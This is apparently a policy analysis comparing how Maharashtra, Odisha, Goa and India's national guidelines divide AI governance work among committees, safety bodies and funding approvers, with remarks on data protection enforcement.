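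Enforcement is the weakest part for now. The Data Protection Board of India is supposed to hear complaints and impose fines, which can reach ₹250 crore for failing to keep data secure. The national IT ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026 but had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) noted in August that courts were already referring people to the board.

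The delay now affects the Act's timetable. *DPDP Dilemma* (Verma, 2026) explains that a rule that took effect on 13 November lets companies apply to the Board to become "consent managers", which help people give and withdraw consent. A Board without members can't decide on those applications. Most of the duties on state departments don't begin until May, so a citizen of Maharashtra has not yet lost much. If the seats are still empty then, there will be no one to enforce those duties.

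The Constitution already gives some protection. In *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), a nine-judge bench of the Supreme Court recognised a fundamental right to privacy. The state may intrude on it only if a law allows the intrusion, the purpose is legitimate and the means are proportionate to that purpose. *Explained* (Kava and Karunakaran) and *Surveillance without statute* (Singh) both note that India has no dedicated law on facial recognition. If a department scanned faces under a Government Resolution alone, a court could well find that an executive order doesn't meet the requirement for a law. The transparency activist Venkatesh Nayak relied on the same judgment in a February 2026 petition asking the Supreme Court to strike down several of the Act's exemptions.

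The data protection law has also made it harder to find out what the state is doing. It amended the Right to Information Act so that offices can refuse to release any personal information, without the public-interest test that used to apply. Another section of the Right to Information Act still lets an office release exempt information when the public interest outweighs the harm, but the office makes that judgement first. The change shouldn't block access to the readiness audits, since an audit of an AI system contains little personal information, but it could prevent a journalist from finding out which official approved a faulty system.

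Since 2022, CERT-In has required government bodies to report cyber incidents within six hours. The rule helps after a breach, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether an AI system treats people fairly.

### One body or several?

Maharashtra seems to be separating promoting AI from controlling its risks, though perhaps not by design. The three committees promote it, a police officer studies wearable devices, and the education committee writes ethical rules for its own sector.

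There is a good case for having separate bodies promote AI and check its risks. The IT and AI department wants projects to go ahead, and safety problems would delay them. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave safety to a separate regulator, because critics had long argued that the commission put promotion ahead of safety. India's national AI guidelines also provide for a separate AI Safety Institute, according to PIB. Specialists are also likely to find more risks. A vice-chancellor, for example, would think of ways AI could harm students that an engineer would miss.

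The argument for a single body is that it would learn about projects early and could act on what it learned. The executive committee will hear about a shared project while departments are still planning it and the design is easy to change. It can refuse to back the project until they fix a problem. A separate panel may hear about the project only later, from the newspapers. Legislators, for example, asked about the gate a week after the system was due to start. Separate panels also leave gaps. Maharashtra has a committee for smart glasses but, as far as the reports show, none for software that decides who gets a benefit, even though such software could harm far more people.

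The nuclear comparison also makes Maharashtra's panels look more powerful than they are. America's nuclear regulator can shut down a reactor, but the smart glasses committee can only send a report to the Home Department, and the education committee can only make recommendations. An independent reviewer with no power to stop anything may be less useful than a slightly biased committee that controls the funding.

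The state could get most of both advantages by appointing an independent reviewer and requiring the reviewer's written opinion before the executive committee approves shared projects that identify people or help decide on benefits. Translation tools should be exempt, or the reviewer would have too much paperwork. If the executive committee wanted to go ahead against the reviewer's advice, the chief secretary could decide. Departments that buy AI on their own would need the same rule, because those purchases may never reach the executive committee. The legislature would have to make its own arrangements, since none of these officials can give orders to the Speaker.

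## How other Indian AI policies divide the work

Maharashtra already had an AI policy with its own committees before the October resolution. News On AIR's *Maharashtra: Cabinet approves MahaAgri-AI 2025-29* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the cabinet approved MahaAgri-AI, a policy on AI in farming that runs until 2029. Its committees have nearly the same names as the new ones but divide the work differently. Odisha, Goa and the national government have each chosen yet another arrangement.

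The number of Indian states with an AI policy depends on what counts as one. Kawale (2026), in *Multiple states roll out independent AI policies to drive investment, jobs*, counted five in April, including Maharashtra. In July the Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research centre at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, listed ten states and territories with a dedicated policy or mission. Its list is generous, since it includes Kerala for a court's rules for judges. The centre counted Maharashtra only for its farm policy, because it still described the state's general AI policy as unfinished three months after the cabinet approved it.

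The table compares the five designs. Goa's column describes the draft of April 2026.

| | Maharashtra farm policy | Maharashtra AI policy | Odisha | Goa (draft) | National guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sets direction** | Steering committee under the chief secretary | Steering committee under the chief secretary | AI Taskforce | Advisory council under the chief minister | AI Governance Group |
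| **Approves money** | The same steering committee | Executive committee under the IT and AI secretary | Unclear, though departments can buy their own AI tools | The council, then the finance department | None of the three new bodies |
| **Judges technical merit** | Technical committee | Technical committee | Probably the AI Cell | Unclear, with a planned AI Authority for risky systems | Expert committee advises, safety institute develops tests |
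| **Carries projects out** | Innovation centre | Not reported | AI Cell and departments | IT department, other departments and a non-profit company | Existing ministries and regulators |
| **Seats for outsiders** | Investors, industry and research bodies, with farmer groups invited | Not reported | Unclear | 10 of 23 | Probably, on the expert committee |

### The farm policy's three tiers

Under the farm policy, a technical committee assesses proposals, a steering committee approves projects and their funding, and an AI and Agritech Innovation Centre carries out the projects. The chief secretary heads the steering committee, as with the AI policy. The government has promised ₹500 crore for the first three years, according to a release quoted in Lokmat Times. In the same release, the government also mentions AI research centres at the state's agricultural universities and expects all these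 bodies to help revise the policy as the technology changes.

The state has published who sits on the farm committees. The technical committee has seats for investors, industry and research bodies, and it invites farmer organisations. This gives it a range of knowledge that a committee of civil servants would lack. An investor can often tell whether a company will survive long enough to maintain its product, and an agricultural scientist can tell whether a pest-detection model trained on cotton in Gujarat is likely to work on cotton in Vidarbha, in eastern Maharashtra.

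Outsiders also bring conflicts of interest. An investor on the committee might have money in a company that is applying, or in its main competitor. Committees usually make members declare their interests and leave the room during discussion of those companies. That is harder in a small field like farm technology, where most experts know each other.

Farmers have a weaker position than investors, because their organisations can speak when invited but don't have a permanent seat, as investors do. This seems the wrong way round for a policy meant to help farmers, who are most likely to notice that an app needs a better phone signal than their village has, or that its advice to spray arrives after the rain.

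### Approving money one level lower

Maharashtra's two policies differ mainly in who approves the money. The chief secretary's committee approves farm projects and their funds. Under the AI policy, a committee headed by the secretary of the IT and AI department approves subsidies, as Deccan Chronicle and other outlets reported in October. The chief secretary's committee only oversees that policy.

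A firm that invests ₹150 crore in an AI facility could get a capital subsidy of up to ₹30 crore from the executive committee, while a farm project that costs the state ₹1 crore needs approval from a committee under Maharashtra's most senior civil servant.

The best argument for approving subsidies at the lower level is speed. If the AI policy's steering committee also approved them, a firm could wait up to six months for the committee's next meeting, and many startups don't have enough cash to wait that long.

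The number of proposals matters too. The farm policy's ₹500 crore works out to about ₹167 crore a year. If the average project costs ₹5 crore, the steering committee has about 33 projects a year to consider, or eight a quarter, which senior officials can manage. The AI policy could lead to about 80 small awards a month, which is more than any chief secretary has time to consider.

The two committees also make different kinds of decisions. A farm project uses public money for something the state wants done, so someone has to decide whether it is worth more than a new irrigation canal or a veterinary clinic, and a chief secretary is well placed to do that. A subsidy under fixed rules mostly requires checking that the firm qualifies, which a department can do.

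The argument for the higher level is that awards would get more scrutiny, because the chief secretary answers for the whole administration and has less reason than the IT and AI secretary to want a high total of AI investment. But a senior committee can still approve whatever its technical advisers send it, particularly at the end of a long agenda. The lower level is probably right for most of the AI policy's awards. A second opinion from the chief secretary would make sense for the largest, and the farm policy shows that the state is willing to ask for one.

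### Who decides on a farm AI project now?

The October resolution is not known to have changed the farm policy, which still has three years to run. The safest assumption is that both sets of committees are in force. The body that decides would then depend on what the applicant wants:

- **Project money:** If the agriculture department wants farm policy funds for a pest-warning service, the farm steering committee decides.
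- **A subsidy for a firm:** If a company wants help with the cost of a factory for AI-guided sprayers, it applies under the AI policy, and the executive committee decides.
- **Help from other departments:** If the pest-warning service also needs land records and shared computing, the farm committee could approve the money while the executive committee coordinates the departments.

In the last case, two technical committees might examine the same system. The state could avoid this by letting the AI policy's technical committee accept the farm committee's findings unless the project has changed. The two steering committees are less of a problem because they have the same head, who can settle a dispute between them without convening either. But PTI's list of officials on the AI policy's steering committee includes no one from agriculture, so that committee could easily make decisions about farm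 AI without hearing from the department that runs it.

The two policies also plan overlapping centres. One of the AI policy's six planned Centres of Excellence is for agriculture, although the farm policy already provides for an innovation centre and the university research centres. The state would save money by designating one of these as the Centre of Excellence. In December, Prahaar reported on funding for three centres, but it is unclear whether any of them will work on farming.

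Projects can also start with the chief minister, Fadnavis. On 21 August 2026, he directed the agriculture department to run an AI pilot with 10,000 farmers, according to Prokerala's *Maharashtra to implement project on AI and 'Digital Twin Learning'* (2026). A digital twin is a computer model of a real thing, in this case probably a field, that updates as new measurements arrive. The pilot will combine data from satellites, drones and soil sensors to advise growers of eight crops, including cotton, sugarcane and onions.

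The Agricultural Development Trust in Baramati, a town south-east of Pune, developed the idea. Its chief executive, Nilesh Nalawade, told the meeting about its earlier AI project with sugarcane farmers, according to Hindustan Times' *State to launch AI-based farming pilot project with 10,000 participants* (2026). So the trust, an outside organisation, presented the project to the chief minister, who told a department to carry it out. The farm committees may have examined the plan beforehand, or they may still have to approve its budget. Either way, a technical committee would find it awkward to reject a project the chief minister has already announced.

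### What the farm policy has produced

The farm policy has had 16 months longer than the October committees to show results. By early 2026, the state had established the innovation centre and approved ₹500 crore for the first phase, according to an official in Deccan Chronicle's *Maharashtra To Host AI For Agriculture Summit*. It also planned a global conference and investment summit in Mumbai for 22 and 23 February. There are no public figures for how much of the ₹500 crore has reached projects or how often the committees have met.

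The most impressive number is for Mahavistar, an app with an AI chatbot that gives farming advice. Agriculture minister Dattatray Bharane told the state Assembly in June that it served 40 lakh farmers (IANS, 2026, *Maharashtra's Rs 36,585 Cr Loan Waiver & New Farm Tech*). Maharashtra has roughly 1.5 crore farm holdings, so this would be about a quarter of them. However, the count might include farmers who installed the app once as well as those who ask it something every week. The figure also doesn't show whether the advice improved harvests.

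The August pilot could provide better evidence if the agriculture department designs it well. The department could give the advice to a randomly chosen half of the 10,000 farmers and compare their yields and costs with those of the other half, who would get it a season later. If it instead picks enthusiastic farmers with good irrigation, they will probably do well with or without AI.

Much of the state's money for farm technology doesn't depend on the AI committees. Bharane also described Krishi Samriddhi Yojana, a ₹5,000 crore programme that pays for drones, farmer service centres and organic farming and is ten times the size of the farm AI fund. A village group that wants a drone with AI-guided spraying might do better to seek money from this programme.

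### Odisha

The state of Odisha approved its AI policy in May 2025 and issued operational guidelines in March 2026. The guidelines set up a two-tier Odisha AI Mission, in which an AI Taskforce sets strategic direction and an AI Cell handles execution, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Odisha government issues operational guidelines for AI policy implementation*. The Cell is part of the Odisha Computer Application Centre, the technical arm of the state's IT department. It also helps startups and research institutions develop AI for the state.

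This is simpler than either of Maharashtra's structures. A department with an idea can go to one office with engineers, and the same people can follow the project from design to finished service. But the Cell may end up judging its own work. An engineer who has spent a year on a flood-forecasting model is not the best person to decide whether the state should drop it. In Maharashtra's farm policy, by contrast, one body assesses projects and another carries them out.

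Odisha's structure also has a different purpose. Maharashtra's executive committee spends at least part of its time on subsidies for private investors, while Odisha's Mission mostly helps the government use AI. Tech Observer (2026) reported in February that Odisha's projects start when a department identifies a need, then go through a pilot before launching statewide. The projects included decision support for rural doctors, voice services in the Odia language, farming advice and flood forecasts. The head of the IT department, Vishal Kumar Dev, said the state was also setting aside money for AI and reforming how the government buys it.

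Departments in Odisha have some freedom to buy AI on their own. According to Argus News, a directive in September, probably 2025, told all departments to acquire AI tools and gave them the administrative authority to do so. A department may still need its finance officers to agree, because Indian governments usually separate administrative approval for a purchase from permission to spend the money. The directive also warned staff not to upload confidential data to outside AI platforms.

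Letting departments buy separately is fast and lets each choose what suits its work, but it weakens the state's bargaining power. Ten departments that each want 250 licences will probably pay more per user than Maharashtra, which bought access to Sarvam's Indus for 2,500 officials in a single contract. They may also end up with ten products that can't exchange files.

It is unclear whether Odisha's Taskforce includes anyone from outside government. Blunt Policy, a newsletter, describes it as a "multi-stakeholder advisory body" that approves standards and reviews results, which would suggest some members from industry or universities. Odisha TV calls it only "high-level". There is also little public evidence of how well the Taskforce performs. The list of projects shows that departments are trying AI, but not how many pilots the state has expanded or abandoned. Abandoned pilots would be the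 better sign that someone is checking results.

### Goa

Goa has about 15 lakh people, barely an eighth of Mumbai's population, but its draft policy describes its institutions in far more detail than press accounts give for Maharashtra's. The Government of Goa's *Goa Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2026* (2026) divides the work among these bodies:

- **Advisory council:** The chief minister or another minister chairs it. It meets at least quarterly, approves budgets, reviews progress and issues guidelines.
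- **Nodal department:** The IT department leads on the policy, coordinates shared projects and publishes yearly reports.
- **Mission company:** A non-profit company runs an AI lab, an annual summit and international partnerships.
- **Chief data officer:** A senior official oversees data quality, data sharing and privacy across departments.
- **AI nodal officers:** Each department names a senior officer, who submits a yearly plan for using AI and makes sure its systems follow the policy.

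The council is called advisory, but it can also approve budgets. Ten of its 23 seats go to people from outside the state's administration. Three of them head a university or technical institute, three represent industry associations and two represent startups. The other two seats are for representatives who must include at least one woman and one person from a marginalised community. None of Maharashtra's three October committees is known to have any members from outside the administration.

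Goa's council approves budgets, so its outside members have a more serious conflict of interest than the farm committee's. Startup founders could vote on how much the state spends on startups. However, civil servants and ministers have a majority on the council. Under the draft, departments that want money for AI need approval from the council and then from the finance department, and every grant and incentive must be approved under the state's financial rules.

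That gives Goa two checks on spending where Maharashtra is reported to have one. It could also be slow, because a department that misses a quarterly council meeting might miss the yearly budget and lose a year. Goa can manage the delay more easily because it expects far fewer cases. It aims to support 200 small firms a year, against Maharashtra's 5,000 in total. For a few hundred cases, the council could set the rules and leave individual awards to officials.

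The mission company is a Section 8 company, a non-profit under India's Companies Act. It can usually hire engineers and sign contracts faster than a department can. The risk is that the legislature sees less of a company's work than of a department's. Goa's draft limits this risk by giving the company little to do beyond the lab, events and partnerships. The Maharashtra AI Mission, still only a proposal in News On AIR's *Maharashtra announces AI Policy 2026 to boost industry, governance and public services* (2026), would be the natural body to carry out projects that the October committees approve.

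Goa borrowed the idea of AI nodal officers from Telangana, which has already appointed them, according to the Goa draft. Maharashtra could copy the idea cheaply. Its executive committee would then have one contact in each department who would know which AI systems the department was running.

The draft is also stricter about high-risk systems, which include software that scores people's eligibility for benefits. It requires an impact assessment before the government puts such a system into use. Officials may not base a decision against someone on AI alone, and a person must review and explain the decision. Under those rules, Goa could not automatically stop a woman's welfare payment over a mismatch between two databases.

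The draft repeatedly mentions a "Goa AI Authority", which would classify risky systems and keep a register of these assessments for systems that can produce deepfakes. It budgets for the authority's staff and plans to create it by executive order in 2026. But the section on institutions defines all the other bodies and doesn't mention the authority, so readers can't tell who would head it or whether it could stop a department from using a system.

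Goa launched the policy on 26 October 2026, two days before Maharashtra's resolution, according to Hindustan Times' *Goa launches AI Policy 2026* (2026). It is not established how the final version differs from the draft, including whether the council kept its outside members and whether the authority is properly described. At least one date must have slipped, because the draft promised a working process for impact assessments by September, a month before the launch. The draft also has inconsistent dates, such as an independent evaluation in the fourth year of a three-year policy, which the final version may have corrected.

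If the final policy kept the quarterly rule, the council's first meeting is due by late January 2027, around the same time as the first quarterly review by Maharashtra's executive committee. Goa also wants every government AI system classified by risk by December 2027. The draft promises a public status report each year, so outsiders should be able to check whether Goa meets that target.

### The national guidelines

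India's IT ministry launched national AI governance guidelines in November 2025. They are recommendations, not law, and mostly rely on existing laws to deal with harm from AI. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official explainer, lists three institutions that they recommend. PIB's Hindi version describes their work:

- **AI Governance Group:** coordinates policy across the government and keeps it in line with national priorities.
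- **Technology and Policy Expert Committee:** gives the group expert advice on questions of national and international importance.
- **AI Safety Institute:** does research, drafts standards, develops ways to test AI systems, and advises regulators and industry.

None of the three approves subsidies, which keeps safety advice separate from the IndiaAI Mission's spending. Maharashtra's technical committee does its checking as one step in approving a subsidy, so its members have to raise any safety problem they find during a funding decision.

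One weakness of the national design is that its advice is easy to ignore. The expert committee reports to the governance group, which coordinates ministries that have their own laws and budgets. The explainer mentions no power for the safety institute to block an unsafe system. Under the guidelines, responsible innovation also takes priority over caution when other things are equal, so a ministry that wants to go ahead can cite them in support.

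For Maharashtra, the safety institute could be the most useful of the three. Testing whether a language model gives worse answers in Marathi than in English, or whether a face-matching system makes more mistakes with darker skin, requires specialists, and without the institute every state would have to hire its own. If the institute publishes good tests, the technical committee could require applicants to run them and submit the results. The guidelines also recommend a national system for reporting AI incidents, which would let Maharashtra learn from failures in other states, such as Telangana.

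These benefits depend on how quickly the institutions start work. In February 2026 PIB listed setting up the governance group and the expert committee as short-term steps, and common standards and the incident database as medium-term ones. The explainer's summary presents the safety institute as new, but its detailed recommendation is to give the institute enough resources, which makes more sense for an existing organisation. The IT ministry had announced a safety institute in January 2025.

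The national government has more to show on the spending side. By February, the IndiaAI Mission had more than a third of the 100,000 GPUs it was aiming for, and AIKosh held over 9,500 datasets and 273 AI models. These figures measure supply, not how much anyone uses it, but they show that a mission with staff and a budget can deliver equipment within two years of its approval. The safety institute's results will be harder to measure, because its best result would be a state deciding not to buy a harmful system.
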